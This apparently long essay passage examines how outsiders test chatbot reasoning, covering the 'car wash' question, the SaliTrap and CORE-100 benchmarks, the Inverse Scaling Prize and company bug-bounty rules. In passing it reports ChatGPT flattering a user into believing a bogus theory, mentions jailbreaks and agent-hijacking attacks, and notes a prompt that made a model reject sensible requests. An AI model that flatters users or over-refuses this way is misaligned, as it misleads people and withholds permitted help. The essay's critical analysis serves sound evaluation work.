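| None | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
| Adviser, plus the STAR method | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| Adviser, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |

STAR, a technique for answering interview questions, made the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. The facts included the only information the model needed, that the car was parked in the driveway at home, but its answer was still usually "walk". The gap between 17 successes with STAR and 6 with the facts is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

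Jo attributes the gap to what the model wrote under "task". In all 17 successes the task was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it was about getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car has to get there, "drive" is the natural continuation. This is plausible, though Jo doesn't say whether anyone classified the tasks without knowing the model's answers.

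The evidence for the finer conclusions is much weaker. Jo credits the facts with 10 percentage points on top of STAR and the further background with another 5, but those gains amount to two answers and one answer. Even the full difference between 17 and 20 correct answers would arise by chance about 23 per cent of the time if the extra material did nothing. The paper also describes a "recovery paradox", in which the model was harder to correct after it had used STAR, but it bases this on only four failed STAR answers, two of which recovered.

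The first scoring method gave every set of instructions a score of zero. A program searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any answer with both as ambiguous, so answers that discussed both options never counted as correct. Jo replaced it with a program that looked for 14 ways of recommending driving and 9 of recommending walking. The new program also had to remove the asterisks that Claude uses for bold type, because they broke up the phrases. An amateur with 120 answers could avoid these problems by reading them.

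### What Jo took back

On 7 March InterviewMate got the car wash question wrong. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) traces this partly to ordinary bugs. One made the software treat "should i walk or drive" as almost identical to "tell me about yourself" because both are 22 characters long. With the bugs fixed, InterviewMate still answered "walk".

Jo therefore tested the product's real instructions, which had more than 60 lines and included STAR among many other rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in none of 20 conversations with one user profile (0–16 per cent) and in 6 of 20 with another (15–52 per cent). With the ten-line STAR prompt from the first study, the same model was right 20 times out of 20, and then 100 times out of 100 (96–100 per cent).

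The follow-up, published 11 days after the first paper, has a section of corrections. Jo now thinks that InterviewMate's original "drive" was probably an accident of the user profile and had nothing to do with STAR. The first study's prompts did not match the product's, so its results did not show that the product's design was right. The points credited to each layer of instructions apply only to short prompts. Jo kept the main finding, that STAR helped more than extra facts did.

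The new explanation is that rules such as "Lead with specifics" push the model to answer before it reasons. In one conversation it began with "Walk", worked through STAR, stated that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by telling the user to drive. That fits the explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of ways. Deleting only the rules that require an early answer would have been a better test. Jo also says the newer model follows STAR more reliably, but didn't test that model on the question alone, so the study can't show how much STAR contributed.

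In the follow-up, six answers given with the second profile recommended driving and seven mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two did both. Either the scoring program missed some explanations, or most of the correct answers recommended driving for reasons unrelated to the car, as Sonar's did.

### SaliTrap

A few months later, the question appeared in the title of a paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions. The researchers argue that conspicuous details, such as "50 metres", lead models to calculate and overlook what the task requires.

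In a typical item, someone has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel. The question is how many trips are needed and what they will cost, given the size of the funnel, the distance, the walking speed and the price per trip. The right response is that the sand would fall through the funnel. In other items, a customer wants to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens, and a student plans to study the day after tomorrow to improve their result on an exam they have already taken.

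Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of items. Eight models scored below 30 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's score is 52 to 58 per cent, but that treats the items as independent. The benchmark includes up to five versions of each basic scenario, so there may be as few as 229 scenarios. With that many scenarios, if Claude always got every version of a scenario right or every version wrong, the interval would widen to about 48 to 61 per cent.

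These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because of how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. A program wrote candidate questions and gave them to a strong model. If the trap worked and the wording seemed natural, the question could go into the benchmark. If the trap didn't work, the program rewrote the question to hide it better. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions, a model consistently fails 50 of them, and the tester throws away the rest. The model failed only 5 per cent of the original questions, but it fails all of those that remain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

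The selection also makes the ranking less fair. Four of the 12 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, had already attempted the candidate questions, and the benchmark contains questions chosen because those models failed them. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote and judged candidate questions, which might have helped it.

There is a further problem with the published breakdown. For Claude Opus 4.7, the paper gives 54.8 per cent of traps avoided, 31.1 per cent "hard failures" that never raise an objection, and 13.5 per cent in which the model notices the trap early but goes along with the request. These add up to 99.4 per cent and leave almost nothing for a fourth category, answers that notice the trap late. Yet the paper also says that early noticers make up 53.1 per cent of the answers that noticed the trap but failed, which implies that late noticers are

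13.5 / 0.531 − 13.5 ≈ 11.9 per cent.

The most likely explanation is that the 31.1 per cent includes the items where Claude noticed the trap late. If so, Claude never noticed the trap in about 19 per cent of items.

### Did the missing knowledge come back?

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant common sense or had it but failed to use it, the distinction between competence and performance. They retested four models, adding to the questions either a hint that the task might be impossible or a plain statement that it was a trap. In a third version, they removed the story and asked only whether the impossible task was feasible. The models answered this version correctly in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. With only the hint, Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in 60 per cent of cases and the others in about 90 per cent or more.

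The paper concludes that the models already had the relevant knowledge, but the researchers retested only the questions on which a model had identified the trap and still gone along with the request. Those responses had already showed the relevant knowledge, so the high rates are hardly surprising. For Claude Opus 4.6, these cases made up 13.2 per cent of the benchmark. The retest left out the 41.1 per cent that the paper counts as hard failures, where the knowledge might have been missing.

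A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence. Before every item, the researchers told two models to check that the tools and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5, while hard failures fell to 5 per cent or less. The models could evidently detect most of the problems when told to look for them.

Even so, SaliTrap has no ordinary, feasible tasks, so it can't show whether the instruction also makes models reject sensible requests. Li and colleagues found a similar side effect with a different prompt. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in a question was missing, it made mistakes much more often on questions with no hidden obstacle and did no better on those that had one.

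### What changed on the way

Kévin's question offers two possible actions, one of which is right. SaliTrap's items usually offer no workable action because the premise is impossible, and the model is supposed to say so. A model that learned to object to more requests would do better on SaliTrap, but objecting would not answer Kévin's question. SaliTrap's items are also in Chinese and contain an average of six distracting numbers, while the original had one.

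At least one of the published examples doesn't have an impossible premise. In it, an expedition in a strong magnetic field lists the prices of compasses, says its GPS has failed, and asks for the best way to navigate. The official answer is that a compass won't work there, but a model could reasonably answer the question by suggesting a map and landmarks.

CORE-100, a benchmark by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, stays closer to the original car wash question. It contains 100 everyday choices with a hidden requirement. In 16 of them, as at the car wash, something has to be physically present at the destination. Four models were tested on both benchmarks.

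| Model | Correct on CORE-100's "presence" questions | Traps avoided on SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 41.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely fails to account for the car, yet it is among the worst at rejecting impossible tasks. GPT-5.4 fails to account for the car about half the time but does comparatively well on SaliTrap. The comparison covers only four models, and the tests also differ in language and format, but these results give little reason to treat SaliTrap as a measure of the failure named in its title.

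Li and colleagues cite Kévin's post by name and date, along with Allen, Jo and Opper. Wu and colleagues use the car wash as their main illustration but list none of these four in their references.

SaliTrap has no human baseline either, so nobody knows how many people would calculate the cost of carrying sand in a funnel. In CORE-100's human baseline, raters chose the action that met the hidden requirement 96.5 per cent of the time. However, the researchers kept only the questions on which raters agreed, which raises the human score much as SaliTrap's selection lowers the models' scores.

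### Has training spoiled the question?

A famous question loses value as a test because its answer becomes public too. By late February, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* had asked Google's search AI about the question, and the reply identified it as the "Car Wash Test". If a system can look up the answer on the web, it doesn't need to reason about the car or to have trained on the question.

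The five models that were right every time in Wunderlich's test, including Claude Opus 4.6, had almost certainly not trained on the original post, which was only four days old. Later successes are harder to interpret because newer models may have trained on the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was wrong ten times out of ten in February. GPT-5.4, released in March, correctly answered "drive" to a slightly reworded version in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*.

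In a broader set of questions, Li and colleagues found no such improvement on the same kind of problem. GPT-5.2 answered 63.3 per cent of the presence questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 60.6 per cent. Training on the car wash question could explain better performance on that question alone, but so could luck, because the poll took only one answer from each model.

An outsider could investigate this for a few dollars by asking GPT-5.4 the original question 20 times, then asking it 20 new questions of the same kind. She would also need to test an older model, since the famous question may be easier or harder than the others. It was much harder for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed it in all 20 of Jo's conversations without instructions, although the same version got 69 per cent of CORE-100's presence questions right in July. The post spread because every chatbot Kévin tried had failed,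 so the question made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look worse at such problems than it was. If newer models do better on the famous question than on similar ones, while older models do worse, training on it is a likely explanation.

Willison has a similar problem with his own informal test, which asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) describes asking for other animals on other vehicles to spot-check whether AI companies had trained for the test, and praises a more thorough investigation by Dylan Castillo.

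Another check is to remove the reason for the right answer. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, he should walk, and a model that has only learned to say "drive" will get this wrong. Every scenario in CORE-100 comes in two such versions. Li and colleagues score a model by its selectivity,

S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often it chooses the action that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses the same action after a small edit has removed the requirement. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

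All ten models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 lost more selectivity by acting on absent requirements than by missing real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time a requirement applied, but it also acted on an absent requirement in 18 per cent of answers, so its selectivity was 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Neither Jo's experiments nor SaliTrap included a control in which the requirement was absent. Jo's STAR prompt probably did more than make the model favour driving, because all 100 answers in the follow-up's largest run mentioned that the car had to be there. But when Li and colleagues told four other models to break the goal into steps first, a related instruction, selectivity rose slightly in one and did not clearly improve in the other three.

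The gift-card question will lose its value too if developers train on it, so testers will have to keep writing new pairs. They can use fresh questions to show that a model's success on the car wash question does not carry over to similar problems. Only the developer can check whether the original question was in the training data.

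## How do outsiders' findings reach researchers, and what stops them?

Kévin's car wash question reached two universities because his post happened to spread, and few outsiders can count on that. Some enter contests, contribute to open benchmarks, post on forums, publish papers or write to the company that made the model. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022, is the best documented of these routes because its organisers published their rules, the winning questions and the number of entries that won nothing.

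### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Models normally get better at a task as developers make them larger and train them for longer. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. The organisers, several of them from New York University and the research group FAR AI, suspected that learning to predict text teaches models some bad habits, which further training would strengthen. They offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000.

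*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned, and none won a higher prize. The number of unsuccessful reports is therefore public, which is unusual, but the 11 per cent success rate doesn't show how often entrants were right, because judges also marked entries for importance and novelty. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the first-round announcement, predicted that many rejected entries would be good enough after revision.

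An entry had to contain at least 300 questions, and the organisers recommended about 1,000, so a single striking puzzle was not enough. Entrants also had to plot how well GPT-3 models of different sizes answered their questions. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. This could show whether an entrant who searched for questions that larger GPT-3 models got wrong had found only an oddity of GPT-3.

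Paid crowdworkers checked the entrants' answer keys. Without this check, an entrant could swap the answers in the key to an easy true-or-false quiz and show that better models got lower scores. For each winning task, the crowdworkers answered a random sample of at least 50 questions and agreed with the key 98 to 100 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, complete agreement on 50 questions still allows for disputed answers to about 6 per cent of the rest. Reviewers also considered whether the effect would still appear if somebody wrote new questions from the entrant's description alone.

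The organisers helped entrants meet these demands by supplying a ready-made program for testing GPT-3 and giving free credits to every entrant who asked. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and their results on the private models, and could then improve their entries for the second round. All this took 17 volunteer reviewers, the cooperation of several AI companies and a grant from Open Philanthropy.

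Some faults still got through. After the results came out, a reader noticed that the right answer in a logic task called Modus Tollens was apparently always "yes", so a model that said yes to everything would have scored full marks.

The organisers withheld the larger prizes mainly because no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.

### Hindsight neglect

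The best-known winner was an anonymous entrant who used the name "The Floating Droid". The task, called hindsight neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. On average, such a bet yields

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70,

so David made a bad decision and was lucky. (The announcement gives the average loss as $44, a slip that doesn't affect the answer.)

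The prompt gives the model ten solved examples before this question. In all ten, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could get every example right by judging bets on their odds or only on their outcomes. The two rules give different answers for the first time on the final question. Small models answered more or less at random. Larger ones followed the outcome and were wrong more often than random guessing would be.

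One reader of the announcement was particularly impressed by the entry, while another was surprised that it had won, because many sets of examples could mislead a model in this way. A third thought most people would judge by the outcome too. The organisers replied that crowdworkers had agreed with all the sampled answers, but accepted that many people might get the task wrong and that clearer instructions could improve the task.

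I think the critics were right that the task is weak evidence about whether models can work out the odds, because the examples fit another rule equally well. It is better evidence for the organisers' own claim that correct examples can teach a model the wrong rule. One reader suggested adding an example in which the outcome and the odds disagree, which would be a good control. When the organisers gave Anthropic's models more solved examples, scores rose at every size, but the largest models still did worse than some smaller ones.

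OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then included a chart of the task, an anonymous entry of 315 questions, in its main text to show how hard it is to predict some abilities from smaller models. Accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

The chart makes GPT-4 look better than its results on other tasks do. OpenAI wrote that the model reversed the trend and gave only this task as an example. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's results on five other winning tasks through private correspondence. The model improved on three, gave mixed results on a fourth, and did poorly on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous phrase with a different ending.

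### Six trends that reversed

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) tested whether the trends would continue in larger models. They ran all eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models whose largest member was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell as the models grew and then rose again. On one task they rose throughout, and the other four still showed inverse scaling.

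| Winning task | What the model had to do | Winners' affiliation | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Anonymous | Reversed |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | University of Washington | Reversed |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid inference | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | Reversed |
| NeQA | Notice the word "not" in a question | Stanford University | Reversed |
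| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, errors included | Cavendish Labs | Reversed |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Modulo Research | Reversed |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | FAR AI | Improved throughout |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would answer a question | MIT, Harvard Medical School | Still inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a pattern when told to | University of Sussex, New York University | Still inverse |
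| Prompt Injection | Copy out a command without obeying it | Cavendish Labs, Brown University | Still inverse |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | National University of Singapore | Still inverse |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In NeQA, for instance, one question is what a beagle is not. A small model can do neither task, so it answers at random. A medium-sized one can classify a beagle as a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it does worse than random guessing. A large one can do both. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

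A failure can persist even after the trend reverses. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM model still scored close to or below the smallest one. But adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining inverse trends level out or turn upwards.

The entrants found real failures in the models of 2022, and most of their tasks also exposed failures in models they had never seen. A falling performance curve would lead many people to forecast that the next model would do even worse, and that forecast was wrong more often than right. One reader had predicted this from a kink in many of the first-round curves.

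### Were the winners outsiders?

The affiliations in the table come from the paper's appendix, and none of the named winners is clearly a non-expert. Six of the eleven tasks came entirely from people at universities or academic institutes. Another came from FAR AI, where several of the organisers also worked. Three came from Cavendish Labs and Modulo Research, two small research organisations, one of them with a co-author at Brown. The last came from The Floating Droid, who could have been anyone, including a professional. The paper appeared in 2023, so some affiliations may have changed since people entered. It doesn't break down the unsuccessful entries by affiliation.

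The contest is therefore good evidence that people outside the largest AI companies can find failures that interest those companies, but weak evidence that amateurs can. It also shows that organisers can judge a finding without knowing who made it. Winners became co-authors of the paper, and one is listed under the pseudonym The Floating Droid.

### Open benchmarks and forums

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from the research community, took contributions in a similar way but with no prize money. Contributors submitted their tasks as files on GitHub. In 2023, OpenAI released Evals, its software for writing and running tests, and invited the public to submit tests. To contribute to either project, an outsider has to turn an observation into a set of scored questions in a fixed format, which takes some technical skill.

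Publishing the questions can also spoil them as a test, because later models may be trained on them. While preparing the GPT-4 report, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the model's training data. It left the benchmark out of its results, so the report didn't use the contributors' work to assess GPT-4. The Inverse Scaling Prize kept its models private but published its questions, so any model trained since may have been trained on them.

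Forums are quicker and have fewer requirements. The people who discovered glitch tokens posted their findings on LessWrong, as did the person who noticed an error in a FrontierMath problem. Comments can serve as a fast, free review. In one thread, readers of the prize announcement questioned the instructions for hindsight neglect, proposed a control and predicted the reversal. But nobody on a forum has to check a post, and an unknown writer may get no reply.

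### What companies will accept

Outsiders can report a failure to the company whose model produced it. For ordinary software, many companies run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security holes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40 per cent ran a bounty and 36 per cent had no public reporting channel. Among companies that develop the models themselves, only 8 per cent had no channel.

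Having a channel does not mean that a company wants to hear about wrong answers. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI faults in their policies. Seven policies mentioned hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, and only one of the seven accepted reports of them. (The paper's summary gives this share as 17 per cent, but its own table gives one in seven, or 14.)

The largest companies take much the same line.

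In a policy dated May 2026, Anthropic excludes "model content and responses", including hallucinations, from its bounty. It gives a separate email address for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), safety issues and "similar concerns", and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. It is unclear whether a failed logic puzzle would count. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security holes within three working days, but the policy includes no such promise for reports sent to the other address.

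In March 2026, OpenAI launched a second bounty, for safety problems that are not security holes (OpenAI, 2026). It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of company secrets and ways around account restrictions, but has no category for reasoning errors. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the reporter can suggest specific steps to fix them. SecurityWeek reports a top payment of $7,500. OpenAI also numbers and publishes security holes that outsiders report, but it excludes hallucinations.

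Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly put hallucinations and factually inaccurate answers out of scope. When Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it asked people to report content problems through the product's feedback function, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that it does not believe a reward programme is the right way to handle such problems.

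None of these schemes pays for a reasoning error on its own. An outsider has the best chance of being paid when faulty reasoning makes an agent do damage. The tester with the watch puzzle would get nothing for showing that a chatbot ignores a stated error in an instrument. OpenAI might pay her if the same flaw made an agent misspend a customer's money and she could show that the harm was plausible and material.

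Companies have some good reasons for excluding certain AI faults. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies did so because the faults had no demonstrable effect on security, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the faults reliably. A model that gets 1 per cent of answers wrong will make too many errors for a company to pay for each one. An engineer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, while fixing a reasoning flaw may require new training that affects thousands of other answers. Outsiders also struggle to provide the specific steps OpenAI requests, because they don't know how the company trained the model.

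But the policies exclude the area where outsiders have the most to report. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents involving the same kinds of company. Most of the incidents concerned models' outputs, while the policies concentrated on technical faults. Feedback buttons are a poor substitute for a detailed report because a rating doesn't show which control questions the tester tried. Users' ratings can also make a model worse, as OpenAI learned from its flattering GPT-4o update.

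Where a company sets a standard of proof, outsiders can usefully apply it to their own tests. For attacks that hijack an agent, for example, OpenAI requires the behaviour to occur at least half the time. Someone who makes 20 attempts would need at least 15 successes for the whole Wilson interval to lie above 50 per cent.

### Legal protection

Some testers also worry that a company will sue them or close their account. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who look for faults in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI faults included a safe harbour, but only 18 per cent of the others did. By my calculation, about one in five of the 264 companies offered one.

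Even these promises may not cover someone who tests reasoning. Anthropic protects research that follows its bounty policy, but the policy excludes models' answers, and Anthropic reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. The danger is probably small for someone who asks a chatbot logic puzzles, which is ordinary use. It is greater for someone who checks whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, because her questions look the same as an attacker's.

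### Models that disappear

Researchers may also be unable to check a report because the model has changed. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the curves that entrants submitted to the Inverse Scaling Prize. The private models from Anthropic and DeepMind were never available to the public. But anyone can still run the winning questions on GPT-2 and OPT, two open-weight families that the organisers also tested.

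Someone who finds a failure in a commercial chatbot should also test for it on an open-weight model. If the failure does not occur there, researchers can confirm it only while the company leaves the chatbot's model unchanged.

### AI-written reports

Since about 2025, the people who receive reports have had to deal with long, plausible chatbot-written accounts of faults that do not exist. Checking one takes far longer than producing it.

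The small team behind curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into billions of devices, began paying outsiders for security reports in 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one report in 20 was now turning out to be real, compared with more than one in seven in earlier years. A few months earlier, though, he had praised an outsider who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine faults in curl's code and checked them before reporting them.

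Larger organisations have tightened their rules too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting and AI-powered filters for incoming reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports "written by AI". Under a policy adopted in March 2025, LessWrong's moderators reject most first posts that appear machine-written.

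The preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers publish their papers before peer review, introduced two restrictions. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. This affects amateurs who write general essays on why language models can't reason, but not those who report experiments. In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient grounds for a new author to submit papers, so more newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author. This change mainly affected academics new to arXiv, because most amateurs had no such address and already needed an endorsement.

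### Discoveries that a chatbot encouraged

Many people who send in worthless reports sincerely believe them, sometimes because a chatbot has persuaded them. In August 2025 The New York Times described a Canadian recruiter with no training in mathematics who spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a supposed new theory of numbers. He asked dozens of times whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT kept answering that it was. He wrote to experts and government agencies about it. He stopped believing in the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not genuine.

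Someone who thinks she has found a flaw in a chatbot may show it the mistake and ask whether this reveals a fundamental limit of language models. The chatbot may well agree and supply a detailed theory. Because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, that theory is not evidence of such a limit.

She can protect herself by asking a different company's model for the strongest objection to her claim, and by presenting the claim as someone else's so that the model is less likely to flatter her.

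### What gatekeeping costs

Every filter loses some good reports, and the loss is hard to see because nobody follows up the rejected ones. Piao and colleagues recount that even an established research team, led by Nicholas Boucher, got little response when it reported a weakness in several commercial language systems, and most of the suppliers did not fix it at the time. An unknown hobbyist would probably have done no better. Outsiders can also lose the credit for a finding that does get through. One of the car wash benchmarks, for example, cited none of the people who had first tested the question.

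Reviewing every report carefully also wastes time. Suppose a team receives 200 reports, of which ten describe real faults, and each report takes an hour to investigate properly. Investigating them all would take 200 hours, or 20 hours for each real fault.

Now suppose that somebody first spends five minutes on each report, rerunning the question a few times. This quick check rejects 90 per cent of the bad reports but also, by mistake, one of the ten good ones. The team then has 19 bad reports and 9 good ones left to investigate, and the total time is

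200 × 5 minutes + 28 × 1 hour ≈ 45 hours,

or about five hours per real fault. The team has lost one finding and saved 155 hours, which it could spend fixing the other nine. Even a team that cared a great deal about outsiders would probably accept that exchange.

Checking credentials is even faster, taking only seconds, but it excludes different people. A team that read only reports from universities and companies would have discarded the report on hindsight neglect without reading it, and kept any bad reports that academics sent in. Rerunning the question applies the same test to professors and hobbyists, but no five-minute check exists for a theory about why the model fails. Screening by reputation is easier to defend for such theories, though it is still unfair to the occasional outsider with a good one.

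### A report that is cheap to check

How long a report takes to assess depends largely on how its author writes it. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to describe the behaviour they were testing, explain why they expected the failure and why it mattered, say how they had produced the test questions, and state what expertise checking the answers would require. An amateur can cover the same points in a page.

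The tester with the watch puzzle might write this:

> When a question states that an instrument is wrong, this chatbot tends to ignore the correction unless asked to show its working. I tested the free web version of [product name, version if shown] on 3 October 2026, with memory switched off. I asked, "Nadia reaches the platform when her watch, which is ten minutes ahead of the real time, shows 9:45. Her train leaves on time at 9:40. Has she missed it?" She hasn't, because the real time is 9:35, and all eight people I asked agreed. The chatbot was wrong in 17 of 20 new conversations (95 per cent interval 64 to 95 per cent). It was right every time when asked only for the real time, and 19 times out of 20 when asked to write out its working. After settling on the claim, I wrote 12 new questions. The chatbot was right on all six where the correction makes no difference, and on one of the six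 where it does. I also tried one earlier wording, which two people found ambiguous. All transcripts are attached.

A reviewer can test the main result in a couple of minutes by pasting the question into five new conversations. If the chatbot really fails 85 per cent of the time, there is a 97 per cent chance that it will fail at least three of the five. If it fails only 5 per cent of the time, and the tester was unlucky or careless, that chance is about one in 900.

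The details that seem fussy save the reviewer time. She needs the date to tell whether a failed check means that the report was wrong or that the company has changed the model, and she needs the earlier wording to tell how many attempts the result took. The line about the eight people is there to address the first objection most readers would raise.

The tester should write the report herself, or at least check every line against the transcripts. If a chatbot drafts it, she should say so, as some bounty rules now require. She should report the result separately from her theory about its cause, so that a reader who rejects the theory can still use the result. She may want to publish only some of the 12 new questions and offer the rest privately to anyone who wants to test a later model.
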